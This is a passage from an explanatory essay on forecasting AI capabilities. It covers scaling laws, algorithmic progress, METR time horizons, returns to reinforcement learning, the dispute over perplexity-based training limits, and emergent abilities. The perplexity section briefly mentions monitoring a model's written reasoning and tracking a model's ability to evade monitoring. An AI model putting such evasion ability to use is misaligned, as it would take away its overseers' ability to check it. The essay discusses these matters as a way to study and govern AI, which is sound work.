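The value of E is uncertain. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their fit put E at 1.82. The original and new formulas give similar losses for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97, but the original implies that further scaling could reduce the loss by up to 0.25, and the new one by only 0.16. A scaling law that is accurate near the models it was fitted to can still give misleading forecasts when extrapolated far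 beyond them.

OpenAI made the most famous prediction of this kind for GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report describes a simpler formula, loss = aC^b + c, where C is training compute. OpenAI fitted the formula to smaller models trained the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute (about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4). Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without looking at partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. The final loss closely matched the prediction.

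An outside forecaster has a harder job than OpenAI, which knew how much compute it would use and could keep its methods the same from the small runs to the large one. Someone forecasting the best model of 2030 doesn't know how much compute or which methods its developer will use, and better methods change the constants in the formula.

### From compute to effective compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same result. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues measured it using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each year has the same effect as adding parameters and data. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months.

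Newer estimates are based on what models can do. Epoch AI combines its capability scores with training compute data to estimate how much of the improvement among leading models came from compute and how much from software. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used the length of the tasks that models complete to estimate a rate of about 3.5-fold a year.

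Estimates based on prices are higher. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competition cuts profit margins. When the researchers included only openly available models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimated algorithmic progress at about threefold a year.

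If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or tenfold in about ten months. Multiplying the two rates assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by several of the researchers behind *The Price of Progress*, disputes this assumption. Ho's rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed individual innovations from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Published results on other innovations brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

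Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers, which underlie today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so it is barely detectable in experiments on small models. Once the researchers extrapolated this advantage to larger models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

Suppose an algorithm cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that factor doubles with every further order of magnitude. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the factor is 128. If a chip shortage stops developers at 10²³ FLOP, it is only 16. A slowdown in compute would then also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who treated the two as independent would underestimate the effect on capability.

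It is unclear whether today's algorithmic progress works like this. In the same experiments, many innovations other than the transformer depended little on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks much algorithmic progress might need growing scale. As evidence against this, Davidson cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which assessed Anthropic and found no foreseeable bottlenecks to AI research there. Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the time, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

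### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Epoch AI calculates the ECI with the same kind of statistical model as its mathematics index, but uses whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The method finds the AI model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best reproduce all the scores. Two AI models can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common, provided that other models share benchmarks with both. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic also calculates its own version, which adds internal tests.

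The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 and places every other model relative to them. A ten-point gain is half the distance between those two models, not a 10% gain in ability.

A quick check against Epoch AI's scores for individual models roughly supports its growth rates of 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 without. The best score among models without reasoning rose from 126.2 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 137.6 (GPT-4.5, February 2025), or 5.8 points a year. The best score among reasoning models rose from 136.6 (o1-mini, September 2024) to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026), or 14.9 points a year. Researchers still dispute whether the faster growth counts as a sudden break.

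A single score is quite uncertain. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change of method that gives better-justified intervals and allows direct comparisons between models.

Training compute explains little of the recent rise in capability scores. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 12 points higher. Grok 4 had the largest known training run at the time, but it scored 146.9, three points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later.

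Comparing models of different sizes from one family makes it easier to isolate the effect of compute. Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so their training compute differs only because of their parameter counts. The ECI rose from 115.4 for the model with 8 billion parameters to 125.5 for the one with 70 billion, or about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute. It reached 129.0 for the model with 405 billion parameters, a further gain of less than 5 points per tenfold increase.

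At 5 points per order of magnitude, fivefold yearly growth in compute would add only 3.5 points a year. This figure is rough because the intervals around the three scores are wide and the largest model would have benefited from more text. But it is so far below the recent 14 points a year that something other than larger pre-training runs must account for most of that growth.

### METR's time horizons

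METR measures progress in a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a skilled person takes to complete a task. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the human time increases. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons at 80% reliability, which are shorter. The model may finish a task much faster than a person does.

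In the first version, in March 2025, METR found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that the doubling time had been about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025 up to August. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

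| Period or report | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models instead reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

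Some of the apparent acceleration may come from changes to the test. METR keeps adding longer tasks and acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes (METR, 2026). For the January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take. An error in those estimates would change the measured horizons of the best models, because shorter tasks hardly distinguish between them any more.

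Progress on tasks with checkable answers may also not carry over to other work. The November update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored the arguments less well than people did. A forecast that models will soon have a one-month horizon therefore applies mainly to software and similar work.

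### Two trends that share a calendar

One can combine the growth rates of compute and time horizons to see how much longer the horizon gets each time compute grows tenfold. If compute doubles every 5.2 months and the horizon every 3.6 months, then over any period

horizon ∝ compute^(5.2 ÷ 3.6) = compute^1.44

Tenfold compute then goes with a horizon 10^1.44, or about 28, times as long.

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a post from 2025, reached a much lower figure by plotting METR's horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Horizons were about five times longer for each tenfold increase in compute, or 3.2 times longer among the four GPT models alone. The calendar trends of the time imply almost the same relationship. With compute doubling every 5.2 months and horizons every seven, the exponent is 5.2 ÷ 7 = 0.74, so a tenfold increase in compute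 corresponds to a 5.5-fold increase in horizon.

The increase from fivefold to 28-fold does not show that compute became more powerful. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic scales, even if neither affects the other. The slope of that line is only the ratio of their growth rates, so it changes if one of them speeds up for unrelated reasons.

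The 28-fold figure is arbitrary because it depends on which compute trend is used. Compute for the largest known training run grew only about 1.7-fold a year between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, tenfold growth takes 4.3 years, during which a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow more than 20,000-fold. That increase could not be attributed to compute alone, because algorithms, reinforcement learning and the use of inference compute were also improving.

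The 2025 post warned about this, noting that Qwen2 72B, a Chinese model from 2024, used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer time horizon. Release date also correlated with horizon better than compute did. One reply pointed out that METR tests mainly frontier models, which hides part of the effect of compute, and that training models of different sizes with the same methods would probably show a stronger relationship.

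The post still extrapolated its line and concluded that a model would need about 10³⁵ FLOP to complete tasks that take a person 100 years. The same line gives a horizon of roughly three hours for a model with Astra's estimated compute, the highest of any known model. The best horizon was already nine times as long in November 2026. Forecasts of this kind will underestimate progress whenever developers find a way to improve models with little extra training compute.

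### Horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues tried to turn the shared trend into a causal model. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor A. They also assume that A improves through experiments, which use compute as well:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as algorithms improve. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Growth in the model then depends only on training and experimental compute. Since both compute and horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the growth rate of the horizon must be proportional to that of compute, so halving one would halve the other.

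The team tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used nearly the same methods for several model sizes. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened for the largest models, and adjusting for the text those models lacked raised the share explained to 95%. The team does not consider the test decisive, and it estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

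They then applied the model to OpenAI's plans for compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay it by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

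Those dates already look too late. Going from 27 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen around September 2027. If compute growth halved immediately and the model were right, the date would move to mid-2028.

The acceleration also casts doubt on the model's assumption that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Horizon growth went from 3.3-fold to tenfold a year, which is almost twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Under that assumption, compute growth should have sped up just as much, but OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, grew about threefold in both 2024 and 2025. The projected delays, including the seven-year delay at 80% reliability, depend on the ratio between these growth rates, which changed within a year of publication.

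One possible explanation is research labour. The main version of the model leaves it out, so it assumes that AI systems cannot speed up AI research without more compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

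In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger offers another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have sped up because it began to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had earlier. In that case, each company would get the speed-up once, and a forecaster should not expect another doubling. If AI labour was the cause instead, progress could keep accelerating even while compute growth slows.

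### Returns to reinforcement learning

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to keep improving models. Pre-training had scaled up little since GPT-4. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute, but OpenAI soon retired it. Developers instead applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pre-trained models, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5.

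Ord's main objection is that a model learns far less from each unit of reinforcement learning than from each unit of pre-training. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens before a grader marks its answer right or wrong, and that mark carries at most one bit of information. If a token of ordinary text carries about one bit that the model can learn from, pre-training provides 10,000 times as much information for the same number of tokens. Ord estimates that pre-training provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much information per hour of training, depending on the length of the task.

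Ord also compared two OpenAI graphs that plot o1's score on a mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for inference and one for reinforcement learning. Raising the score from roughly 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much inference compute. The line for reinforcement learning was only half as steep, so the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

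Developers can afford such increases only from a small base. If reinforcement learning takes 0.1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it a hundredfold and spend about a tenth of the original budget on it. A second hundredfold increase would cost ten times the original budget. On this view, the gains of 2024 and 2025 were partly a one-off benefit of starting with little spending on reinforcement learning.

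One reply is that some bits are more valuable than others. Learning whether a proof is correct may improve a model's reasoning more than learning which of two synonyms a writer chose. Another is that reinforcement learning can raise the level at which extra inference compute stops helping. GPT-4, for example, would not match GPT-5 however long it worked on a hard problem. Comparing slopes in the middle of the curve does not measure this effect.

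Counting FLOP may also understate how much chip time reinforcement learning takes. A commenter on the 2025 post about compute and task length calculated that a large model generating attempts might use only about 12% of its chips' top speed, compared with 40% in pre-training. Each FLOP would then take more than three times as much chip time.

Ord's argument implies that progress should slow as reinforcement learning takes up more of the budget. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, forecast that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when the horizon was still growing tenfold a year. This counts against a quick end to the gains, but OpenAI's pre-training also began to improve rapidly in early 2026 and may have made up for falling returns to reinforcement learning. Measuring progress on finished models can't separate the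 two effects.

### The dispute over perplexity

In a November 2026 essay, Pachocki proposed a measure that isolates pre-training. OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on internal code it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The corresponding perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

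Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit based on perplexity accounts for better algorithms that let developers build stronger models with the same compute.

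The curve also shows that perplexity does not capture all gains in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a temporary improvement with GPT-4.5. The ECI rose by 27 points over the same period, so almost all of OpenAI's progress must have come from reinforcement learning and the other stages after pre-training.

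Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to relying on loss. The first was that loss misses much of what makes models capable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) give Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index | ECI |
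|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is far more capable. Anthropic's own models show the same effect on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite almost identical losses.

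Loss still predicts capability when models' later training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower loss scores about ten points higher. This supports Kaplan's view that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, also quotes Kaplan's remark that loss is "a far better metric" of capability than total training compute. A good estimate of loss is therefore useful, but forecasters also need a separate estimate for everything after pre-training.

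In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured that second part using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov calculated the perplexity of the pre-trained models behind them and found that, at the same perplexity, models gained 6.9 ECI points a year (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore leave about half of the progress unaffected. The leading closed models may behave differently, and developers facing such a limit would put more effort into the later stages than the developers in this sample did.

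Kaplan's second objection was that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, though it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything so obvious, but subtler changes to the data or the training objective might be hard to distinguish from legitimate choices.

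The third objection was that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and, according to 凤凰网, has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan proposed tracking loss, overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still favour a limit on perplexity as part of a larger agreement.

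Comparing loss between companies is harder than comparing it within one. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, they will report losses of 0.90 and 0.75. On OpenAI's curve, that difference of 0.15 is about the distance from GPT-4 to the model that produced new mathematics. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead, as long as everyone uses the same text.

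OpenAI's curve may have a similar flaw. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it does not correct for a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly an artefact of measurement. He also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress. Ivanov's data weaken this objection for open models, because measuring perplexity on code rather than ordinary web text made little difference.

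Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The earlier values on the curve are little help in predicting them. When OpenAI published those values, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

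## Judging whether a single skill will appear suddenly

Loss is a poor guide to any single skill because it averages over every token in a text. Suppose one token in a million is part of the answer to an addition problem, and a model goes from giving the right digit a probability of 10%, no better than guessing, to giving it 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.01, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000023. For a model of Chinchilla's size, ten times as much compute lowers the average loss by 0.072, about 30,000 times that amount, so the loss curve wouldn't show that the model had learned to add.

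A model's loss can fall smoothly even if it learns every skill abruptly. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn a huge number of separate skills, each all at once, starting with the most useful. Each skill would lower the loss by a small step, and thousands of these steps at different points would add up to a curve that looks smooth. Researchers have to test skills one at a time to find out whether models learn this way.

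### The first reports of sudden skills

Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples of sudden improvement in 2022. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%. The share of short programs that Google's models wrote correctly rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase.

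Later that year Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases from published results. They called an ability emergent if extrapolating from smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In most tests, the model saw a few solved examples in its prompt and then had to solve a new problem. They plotted scores against training compute and noted where each score first rose clearly above chance.

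| Skill | Model family | Training compute where it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems, with written reasoning | LaMDA (Google) | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to questions that invite false ones | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

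Experts misjudged the last skill in the table. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single example, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept essentially the same design as GPT-3 and rose well above chance when its training compute increased from about 3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

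Wei and colleagues warned that better data or training methods can lower these thresholds. In another of their examples, researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models (trained them further on a particular task) to write out intermediate steps. Writing out the steps began to help with eight-digit addition at 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute at which GPT-3 managed five-digit addition from a few examples.

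The team also found that on six tasks where scores rose suddenly, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models that still scored near chance. But the team could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

### How all-or-nothing scoring produces jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each step of an answer right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. For an answer with 20 steps:

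| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

If only perfect answers are counted, a model that steadily makes fewer wrong steps will seem to barely improve and then leap. Small tests make the leap look sharper. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will get about 1.2% of 20-step answers entirely right, so it would score zero on a 50-question test more than half the time.

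The team tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives full marks if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and no marks otherwise. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use these two rules. More convincingly, LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they rescored its existing answers with the Brier score,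 which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

The team also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

But strict scoring explains only part of the jump in GPT-3's addition score, because addition also improved much faster than text prediction in general. In the simple model above, the logarithm of the score is proportional to the loss on the answer, however many digits the answer has. When the score rose from 8% to 80%, the loss on the answer therefore fell about 11-fold, with a 13-fold increase in training compute. Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times as much compute removes only about 29% of the overall text-prediction loss that scaling can remove.

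The assumption of independent errors also matters, and the team acknowledged that it isn't true. A task with one hard step can produce a real jump. For example, a model might perform 19 of the 20 steps perfectly and always fail the last one. Its average accuracy is 95% per step, but it never completes the task. If the next model learns the missing step, success goes from 0% to 100%, and the jump would not have been predictable from the first model's average.

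Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the emergent abilities reported up to then were probably artefacts of measurement, but they did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Why smooth scores may not help a forecaster

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 study, accepted that some jumps disappear under softer scoring but thought that this missed the point. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is no use even though it is close. For many tasks, people need complete success, so a jump in complete success matters regardless of how softer scores change.

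Wei also pointed to tasks where softer scoring does not remove the jump. When models convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself bends sharply. On other tasks, partial-credit scores rise at the same model size as strict ones. Some scores get worse over several model sizes before they rise sharply, which is hard to explain as steady progress hidden by strict scoring.

Wei agreed that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the mirage paper did not explain how to predict which measures would jump, or when.

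Both sides can be right, because a model's accuracy on each step of a task can rise steadily while its usefulness jumps. A company preparing for AI that can break into its network cares about usefulness. The steady rise in accuracy helps it prepare only if someone measures that accuracy beforehand and correctly converts it into a chance of success.

That conversion is harder than the 20-step example suggests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked at multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 5% and the three wrong ones 3%, 1% and 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. It answers correctly because the right option is the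 most probable of the four. A larger model doubles the right option's probability to 10% but gives one of the wrong ones 12%, so it answers incorrectly.

The team studied five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a set of difficult school science questions, the probability of the right answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the team divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of the listed options, as multiple-choice scoring does. The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps in 2023, did not restore the relationship, so using it does not make scores on individual questions predictable.

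*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another proposed explanation for the jumps, which is that larger models become predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt, and that training them to follow instructions adds to this. On this account, a score on a particular task may jump because the model can now interpret the task correctly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness of emergence contested.

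### DeepMind's review of reported jumps

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on testing each generation of models before the next one arrives, which would fail if a dangerous skill went from absent to reliable in one step. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) therefore searched the literature on emergence for large jumps in capability.

Shah and colleagues found that on most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%, and they describe two. One was GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems, where the larger model had used more than ten times as much training compute. The other was GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of its outcome. Competition organisers had selected that task because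 larger models did worse on it. Shah and colleagues used Epoch AI's estimates to put the increase in compute between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at about tenfold.

This suggests that developers would see fewer surprises if they tested models at smaller intervals of compute. When compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years, which is usually enough time for a developer to test several models. But effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, has recently grown tenfold in about ten months. If a skill depends on effective compute, a developer has less time between the last model that fails and the first that succeeds.

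The review searched for examples of jumps. These can't be used to estimate what share of all skills jump, because researchers publish results on the tasks they happen to test and are more likely to write about striking results. A jump of 50 points can also be dangerous. If a model succeeds half the time and can fail without penalty, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Shah and colleagues argue that the risks they worry about most involve complex plans, which require reliable performance. Their argument is less reassuring for tasks such as finding a working software exploit, where an attacker can often try again.

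Shah and colleagues raise two further doubts about their own evidence. Researchers may identify a smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, so its smoothness may partly reflect hindsight. Most studies also change only the size of the model and keep the prompt and tools the same, but in practice someone may discover a better way to use a model that is already available. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. Such a gain requires no new training run, so a forecast based on training compute will miss it.

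### Ways to see a skill coming

The simplest method is to score the skill more finely. A tester can give partial credit, record the probability of the correct answer, or let the model attempt each problem many times. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts will probably all fail, but 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including a success. With enough attempts, a tester can see the success rate rise from 0.1% to 0.5% long before the skill is useful.

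Repeated attempts cannot help with problems that small models never solve. To forecast GPT-4's programming ability, OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once. Shah and colleagues point out that this limits forecasts to tasks that today's models sometimes complete. Programming also has no obvious form of partial credit, since a program that is nearly right may not run.

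A forecaster can also fit one curve across many existing models, as Yangjun Ruan and colleagues did in 2024 with models from many developers. As Shah and colleagues describe the work, three underlying factors explained most of the variation in eight benchmark scores, and the most important one rose smoothly over five orders of magnitude of compute. Ruan's team then accurately predicted the larger models' results on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Using many models helps because five widely spaced points can make a smooth curve look like a sudden jump. But the team chose skills that were already known to have appeared, and it is harder to predict a skill that no model has yet.

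Fine-tuning small models can give information about skills they do not yet show. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a task begin to succeed at a smaller scale than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. They varied the amount of fine-tuning data, measured how this threshold changed, and extrapolated to estimate the scale at which models would succeed without fine-tuning. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the skill. At fivefold growth a year, that is about ten months' warning. The method requires suitable training examples. These may not exist for a new kind of cyberattack, and a developer may not want to create them for a biological weapon.

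A newer approach forecasts a skill from a change inside the model that comes before it during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses such a change to predict when a training run will produce induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. To measure false alarms, the researchers also made the skill impossible in some training runs by removing data or changing the model's design. The method passed a blind test whose criteria the researchers had set in advance. This is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, but copying a pattern is a very simple skill, and nobody knows the equivalent warning signs for planning a cyberattack.

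### Where these forecasts fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to loss. Only 18 of them (39%) improved in the smooth way that the usual formula assumes. On the other 61%, scores fell as loss improved, went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. Sudden jumps are therefore only part of that 61%, but a forecaster who picks a task and assumes a smooth curve will still be wrong more often than not.

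The results also depended on details of the experiment. The team compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three of them followed visibly different trends from one study to the other. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used different models and more answer choices. Scores on a test of yes-or-no questions seemed to have no trend in one study only because that study's models were too similar in loss. A forecaster needs to check a curve on models and test conditions like those in the forecast before trusting it.

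Small models can also mislead because good training settings are harder to find for them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many combinations of settings, such as how strongly each batch changes the weights. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The team could not find a reliable scaling law with only 4 or 16 combinations per size, but found an accurate one with 256. They measured loss rather than skills, but if poor settings hold back the small models in a comparison more than the large ones, the large ones will seem to have jumped. Even with careful tuning, small errors in the fitted curve grow when a forecaster extends it to much larger models.

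Whether a model learns a skill also depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared training runs that were identical except for their random starting weights. On a simple repetition task, some small models learned the skill and others of the same size never did, while all ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied from run to run. A threshold based on one model of each size therefore depends partly on chance, and a developer that can train its largest model only once can at best estimate the probability that the skill will appear.

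### A procedure for one skill

A forecaster who wants to know whether the next model will, for example, carry out a 20-step network intrusion could proceed as follows.

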